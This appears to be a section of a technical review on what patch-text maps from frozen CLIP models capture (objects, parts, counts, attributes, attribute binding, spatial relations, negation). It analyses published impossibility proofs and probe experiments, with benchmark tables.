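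## Which objects, attributes and relations the maps can show

Segmentation benchmarks mostly test the names of objects and materials such as grass or water. A user may also want to find part of an object, tell a red car from a yellow one, count sheep, or look for a cup to the left of a plate. Maps from frozen models do well with names and much less well with attributes. Counts, relations and negation need more than a single map.

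### Objects from a long list of names

Bousselham and colleagues tested models on 36,702 OpenImages V7 images with thousands of class names, and frozen CLIP models compared well there with networks trained on segmentation masks. GEM, which uses frozen CLIP, scores 50.9 IoU on the OpenImages points, while OVSeg, which was trained on masks, scores 22.5. OVSeg does better on ADE20K, with 29.6 mIoU to GEM's 15.7. Bousselham and colleagues believe that fine-tuning on a smaller, cleaner dataset narrows a network's vocabulary.

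The size of this gap is doubtful, because OVSeg also scores below the unmodified CLIP map, which is usually inverted. The test rescales each prediction and counts every point above 0.5 as part of the object, which may suit some methods better than others. A method that marked every point as the object would score the share of points that lie on the object, so a useless map scores well above zero.

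GroundingSAM, which combines a detector trained on labelled boxes with SAM, scores 53.3, slightly higher than GEM. But in the example pictures, it misses a tattoo and a rope that GEM finds. Both GroundingSAM and OVSeg also miss a violin in a cartoon.

Besides the Batman characters, Zhou and colleagues show MaskCLIP going beyond ordinary categories by finding Bill Gates, telling car brands apart, and distinguishing basketball and football players from each other and from the audience. They give no error rates, and MaskCLIP may be able to separate two characters in one picture by their costumes, without much knowledge of either.

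A label can also be wrong because the right name is missing from the list. In one Pascal Context picture, MaskCLIP labelled a teddy bear "bedclothes". The list had neither "bear" nor "teddy bear", so MaskCLIP could only assign another name, and Zhou and colleagues call "bedclothes" the most closely related class. MaskCLIP+, the network trained on such maps, instead labelled the bear as part of the chair it sat on. Neither label is evidence that CLIP's features fail to represent teddy bears. Running the same features with "teddy bear" on the list would test that.

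### Parts and counts

Two of GEM's failures involve parts. Its map for "Vehicle registration plate" covers the car as well as the plate, and its map for "Human body" covers the body of a car as well as a person. Splitting the first phrase into "Vehicle" and "License plate" reduces the error. Bousselham and colleagues attribute such failures to the text encoder, which is plausible because the new wording leaves the image features unchanged. Two examples don't show how often the maps fail on parts.

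Counting is difficult because a good map for "sheep" has high scores on every sheep, so two sheep standing side by side form one bright region. The number of regions equals the number of sheep only if the sheep stand apart. Changing the text to "three sheep" changes the text vector, but the map still has only one score per patch.

Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) exclude counting from their analysis in *Is CLIP ideal?*, but they measure how CLIP's image embedding handles crowded pictures. In COCO, the average similarity between a picture and the names of its objects falls as the number of labelled objects rises. Beyond six to eight objects, it is about as low as the similarity between those names and pictures of random noise. A patch-text map has less of this problem because it doesn't have to represent all the objects in one vector.

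### Colours, materials and patterns

Zhou and colleagues also show that MaskCLIP can separate a red car from a yellow one and find a blurry car. Zohra and colleagues run a harder test on FG-OVD, a benchmark of fine-grained descriptions. For each annotated box, they pooled the patch features inside it into one vector and compared this with eleven captions, one correct and ten with a changed attribute, such as colour, material or pattern. Random guessing would be right 9.1% of the time.

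The table gives accuracy in percent at 224 pixels. The last column uses unrelated captions as the wrong answers.

| Encoder and attention in the last block | Hard | Medium | Easy | Unrelated captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, query-key | 2.5 | 5.9 | 5.0 | 14.4 |
| ViT-B/16, value-value | 11.2 | 22.9 | 21.3 | 60.9 |
| ViT-B/16, value-value with entmax | 11.9 | 24.1 | 23.1 | 60.9 |
| ViT-L/14, value-value with entmax | 14.9 | 28.8 | 24.0 | 46.6 |

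With value-value attention, ViT-B/16 usually picks the correct caption from among unrelated ones, but on the hard split its accuracy is 11.9%, little better than guessing among eleven captions. If all eleven scores vary independently with the same normal spread, and only the correct caption has a higher mean, that accuracy corresponds to choosing correctly between two captions about 55% of the time.

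The unmodified model scores below chance, so its region vectors must tend to match the wrong captions. This may have the same cause as the inverted maps, but attribute words that score high with every region could also produce this result.

Sharing information between patches helps much less here than in segmentation. Value-value attention with a softmax clearly beats the value-only readout on Pascal VOC, but on FG-OVD it scores 18.4%, compared with 19.0% for the value-only readout, averaged over the hard, medium and easy splits. The test already pools the patches in the box, so further averaging adds little. A finer grid helps more, raising the value-only score to 22.4% at 448 pixels.

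These findings don't contradict the result for the picture of the red and yellow cars, where the map only has to choose between two very different colours. A map that responded only to "red" would pass that test. A red bus next to the yellow car would be a better test, because neither object is a red car.

### Which colour belongs to which shape

Binding means matching each attribute to its object. In a simple example, each patch vector has four entries, for red, blue, cube and sphere. One picture shows a red cube and a blue sphere, and a second shows a blue cube and a red sphere.

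| Vector | Red cube, blue sphere | Blue cube, red sphere |
|---|---|---|
| Patch on the cube | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 1, 0) |
| Patch on the sphere | (0, 1, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 0, 1) |
| Sum | (1, 1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1, 1) |

The map for "red" is bright on the cube in the first picture and on the sphere in the second, so comparing it with the map for "cube" shows the cube's colour. Because the two pictures have identical sums, any text matches both equally well if the model compares it only with the sum.

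CLIP's image embedding behaves much like this sum when we compare it with captions. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) tested CLIP with a correct caption and one with the attributes swapped. CLIP matched 56% of pictures to the correct caption in CLEVR, a dataset of simple coloured shapes. In PUG:SPARE, which contains rendered animals with controlled attributes, it matched 50%, the chance level.

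### A proof that CLIP cannot bind, and its premises

Kang and colleagues argue that this failure is unavoidable for any model that represents pictures and texts as unit vectors and compares them by cosine similarity. They write $i(x)$ for the embedding of a picture of object $x$, $i(x_a)$ for the same object with attribute $a$, and $t(a)$ for the embedding of the attribute's name. The argument runs as follows:

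1. The encoders are ideal, so they can place each picture and text anywhere on the unit sphere.
2. A picture must match the names of objects it contains better than the names of absent ones. Pictures of one object with different attributes must also be more alike than pictures of different objects.
3. The best position for a picture of $x$ and $y$ maximises its similarity to $i(x)$ and $i(y)$ minus its similarity to all other objects. If the embeddings of all objects roughly cancel out, that position is the normalised sum of $i(x)$ and $i(y)$.
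4. An attribute moves an object's embedding slightly towards the attribute's name, giving $i(x_a) = (1-\delta)\,i(x) + p\,t(a)$ with a small $\delta$. If both objects are equally related to the attribute, $p$ is the same for both. A second attribute $b$ similarly adds $q\,t(b)$.
5. Adding the two objects then gives the same vector for either pairing:

$$i(x_a, y_b) \;\propto\; (1-\delta)\big(i(x)+i(y)\big) + p\,t(a) + q\,t(b) \;\propto\; i(x_b, y_a).$$

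The algebra in step 5 is correct, but steps 3 and 4 assume more than step 2 requires, which is only that the right names score higher. Many positions besides the exact sum achieve that. Step 4 assumes that "red" changes a cube and a sphere in the same way. Kang and colleagues added random noise to this change and found that the two pairings still had a cosine of about 1. But in an ideal encoder the extra component could be designed rather than random, and their binding condition only requires a cosine below 1.

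The conclusion in the cube and sphere example no longer follows if each object's vector has a fifth entry. Suppose red and cube count as $+1$, blue and sphere count as $-1$, and the fifth entry is 0.1 times the product of the object's colour and shape values. The first picture then sums to $(1,1,1,1,0.2)$ and the second to $(1,1,1,1,-0.2)$, with a cosine of 0.98 between them. If the captions use the same vectors, each picture matches its own caption best. Each of the single words "red", "blue", "cube" and "sphere" still has a cosine of about 0.5 with both pictures.

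In *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders*, Lo (2026) restates the requirements as axioms and reaches the same conclusion in general. The axioms can all hold at once, so any impossibility result needs a further assumption.

The proofs about relations and negation have similar gaps. For relations, Kang and colleagues consider one picture that shares its object's location with a second picture and its spatial relation with a third. The first picture should resemble both. With $t_1, t_2, t_3$ as the embeddings of three texts, they derive these spatial components:

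$$e_1 \propto t_1+t_2+t_3, \qquad e_2 \propto t_1+t_2-t_3, \qquad e_3 \propto -t_1-t_2+t_3.$$

Since $e_3$ points in the opposite direction to $e_2$, $e_1$ can't be similar to both. The minus signs come from pushing each picture away from texts that don't describe it. If those texts contribute nothing, the components are $t_1+t_2+t_3$, $t_1+t_2$ and $t_3$. The first is then similar to both of the others if the text vectors are perpendicular.

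In one derivation, the embedding of "not a chair" must point exactly opposite the embedding of a picture of a chair. "Not a chair" and "not a penguin" are then as dissimilar as "chair" and "penguin", although most pictures fit both negations. Adding the same direction to the embedding of every negated text removes this conflict for plain object names.

Lo attributes the failure of existing models mainly to training and to the way their embeddings combine concepts. Lo analyses a loss that compares each correct caption with one wrong caption. With probability $\pi$, the wrong caption is the correct one with its attributes swapped. Lo proves that, apart from chance collisions between captions and a small remainder, binding attributes to objects can lower this loss by at most $\pi \ln 2$ compared with ignoring word pairings. If one wrong caption in 10,000 is a swap, the reduction is at most 0.00007.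 Reversing every pairing also raises the loss very little, by $\pi$ times the average score difference between the correct and swapped captions.

### Binding information inside the embeddings

To find out whether CLIP's embeddings contain binding information, Koishigarina and colleagues trained a linear probe for each object, for example to predict the colour of the cube. They tested the probes on combinations not seen in training. With image embeddings, the probes were right 96% of the time on CLEVR and 95% on PUG:SPARE, and with text embeddings they were almost always right. Guessing among the eight possible attributes would be right about 12% of the time.

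Controls test whether a probe is exploiting simple statistics of the embedding. When Koishigarina and colleagues trained encoders to recognise attributes without assigning them to objects, the probe's accuracy on images fell to 66%. In another experiment, a linear classifier had to detect one red sphere among green spheres and red cubes. The other objects already include red and spheres, so a list of the colours and shapes present doesn't show whether there is a red sphere. The classifier's accuracy stayed above 80% with up to 35 objects, while accuracy with a randomly initialised CLIP stayed at chance.

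Crowding weakens the information in image embeddings. Probe accuracy on CLEVR falls from about 90% with two objects to about 60% in the most crowded pictures.

The failure therefore occurs largely when CLIP compares the two embeddings. Koishigarina and colleagues kept both encoders frozen and trained one matrix $A$, using captions with swapped attributes as wrong answers. The new score is

$$\big\langle f(I),\; A\,g(T)\big\rangle,$$

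with $f(I)$ and $g(T)$ as the image and text embeddings. Accuracy rose from 58% to 95% on the CLEVR test pictures and from 50% to 94% on PUG:SPARE. On the swap tests of SugarCrepe, which uses natural captions, it rose from 62% to 74%. A matrix can only rearrange information that the embeddings already contain, so its success is strong evidence that the binding information was there.

Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, examined what form this information takes. A CLIP embedding of a scene is roughly a sum of vectors for its objects, and such sums explain 78% to 83% of the variance for CLEVR pictures. If the vector for "red cube" were just "red" plus "cube", the embedding would not show which colour belonged to which shape, as in the four-entry example. In CLIP, however, the rule that combines a colour and a shape into an object vector seems to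 vary between combinations. Uselis and colleagues argue that this makes it hard for the image and text encoders to learn the same rule.

Small transformers trained from scratch on synthetic scenes with several objects could bind new combinations of concepts if they had seen enough combinations in training. They did this through multiplicative interactions between concepts, much like the fifth entry in the example. This is further evidence that binding is not impossible in general.

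The success of the matrix $A$ doesn't conflict with the complicated rule that Uselis and colleagues found, because Koishigarina and colleagues didn't design their matching test to measure generalisation to new combinations.

These experiments use whole-image embeddings and don't measure patch-text maps. However, Gandelsman and colleagues found that nearly all the information needed to classify a picture reached the image embedding from the patches. If the same holds for binding, the patch features and the attention pattern together must contain the binding information. A well-organised embedding space isn't enough to show that they do. *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations* (2026) found no significant correlation between standard geometric measures and binding performance across 26 vision encoders.

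### Relations and negation from word-by-patch maps

Kang and colleagues address this by keeping the map and learning how to interpret it. They compute the cosine similarity of every text token with every image token, giving a grid of 30 rows and 197 columns for ViT-B/16. A small convolutional network then turns the grid into one score for the image and caption. CLIP stays frozen, but the scoring network needs about 20,000 training samples, so the complete method isn't training-free.

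For "a cube above a sphere", the rows for "cube" and "sphere" show where each object is, and the column numbers identify the patches, so no single patch has to encode "above". Because CLIP's rows for words like "above" are uninformative, Kang and colleagues replace them with a fixed random pattern for each word.

The table gives accuracy in percent for ViT-B/16, with the scoring network trained on COCO pictures.

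| Test | Chance | CLIP | Learned scoring of the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR, binding | 25 | 20.2 | 39.9 |
| Natural Colors Dataset, binding | 50 | 63.1 | 95.7 |
| Visual Genome, attributes | 50 | 61.8 | 68.1 |
| WhatsUp, spatial relations | 25 | 30.5 | 63.7 |
| COCO, spatial relations and location | 50 | 48.9 | 72.4 |
| Visual Genome, spatial relations and location | 50 | 51.5 | 67.0 |
| NegBench on COCO, negation | 25 | 41.5 | 48.6 |
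| NegBench on VOC, negation | 25 | 37.9 | 49.0 |

The improvement on WhatsUp depends on the grid of patch-text similarities as well as on the extra training. When trained on the same synthetic data, a network that scores the grid reaches 62.6% accuracy, while one given only the two final embeddings reaches 25.4%, close to chance. Without the fixed rows for relation words, the grid-scoring network's accuracy drops to 48.6%. The similarities therefore contain usable spatial information, but the scoring network also needs a clear signal for which relation the caption describes.

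Kang and colleagues used unmodified similarities and relied on the scoring network to recognise inverted maps. Repeating the experiment with maps from an edited encoder would show whether better localisation also improves the recognition of relations.

The method reduces accuracy on ordinary classification. With the COCO-trained version, accuracy on Flowers102, a set of flower photographs, falls from 67.7% to 43.7%. This is a large drop, although Kang and colleagues describe the loss in classification as minimal compared with that of other vision-language models.

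Results on negation are less convincing. The version trained on synthetic pictures scores slightly below CLIP on both NegBench tests, while the COCO-trained version improves on CLIP by 7 and 11 points. Negation is also hard to show on a heat map, since no single patch of an empty street shows "no cars". The map would have to show that the score for "car" is low everywhere, which a rescaled map can't do. The original scores might work with a reliable threshold, but scores that all texts share would make one hard to choose.

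Other methods match parts of the caption with parts of the picture. *BindCLIP* (2026) cites evidence that aligning image regions with caption segments at inference recovers accuracy on compositional tests while the encoders stay frozen. However, *ABE-CLIP* (2025) points out that even when the caption is split, CLIP may still struggle to match a short phrase containing one attribute and one object.

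### Absence from a map and absence from the features

A set of features lacks a property only if changing that property in the picture leaves the features unchanged. Kang and colleagues apply this reasoning to embeddings, arguing that if two pictures have the same vector, no scoring method can tell them apart. A missing or misplaced region in a patch-text map is much weaker evidence that the features lack a property, because the map also depends on the readout and the text. For example, rewording the text made the registration plate easier to find, and a single matrix recovered bindings that CLIP's usual comparison had missed.

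A trained readout can also fail when the information it needs is present. When Kang and colleagues replaced the small convolutional network with a small transformer, accuracy on WhatsUp fell from 62.6% to 29.4%, even though the similarity grids contained the same information. They suspect that the transformer overfitted its training data. One failed probe therefore can't establish that the information is absent, though repeated failures with different probes and layers would make that more likely.

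The cause of the low FG-OVD scores is not yet known. Zohra and colleagues suggest that CLIP encodes fine details, but in directions that vary little and contribute little to the similarity with text. Linear probes could test this by predicting colour, material and pattern from the same region vectors, for kinds of object that were not in the training set. High accuracy would indicate that the low scores come from the comparison with captions. If accuracy was high in earlier blocks but near chance in the last one, the details would more likely be lost in the later blocks.
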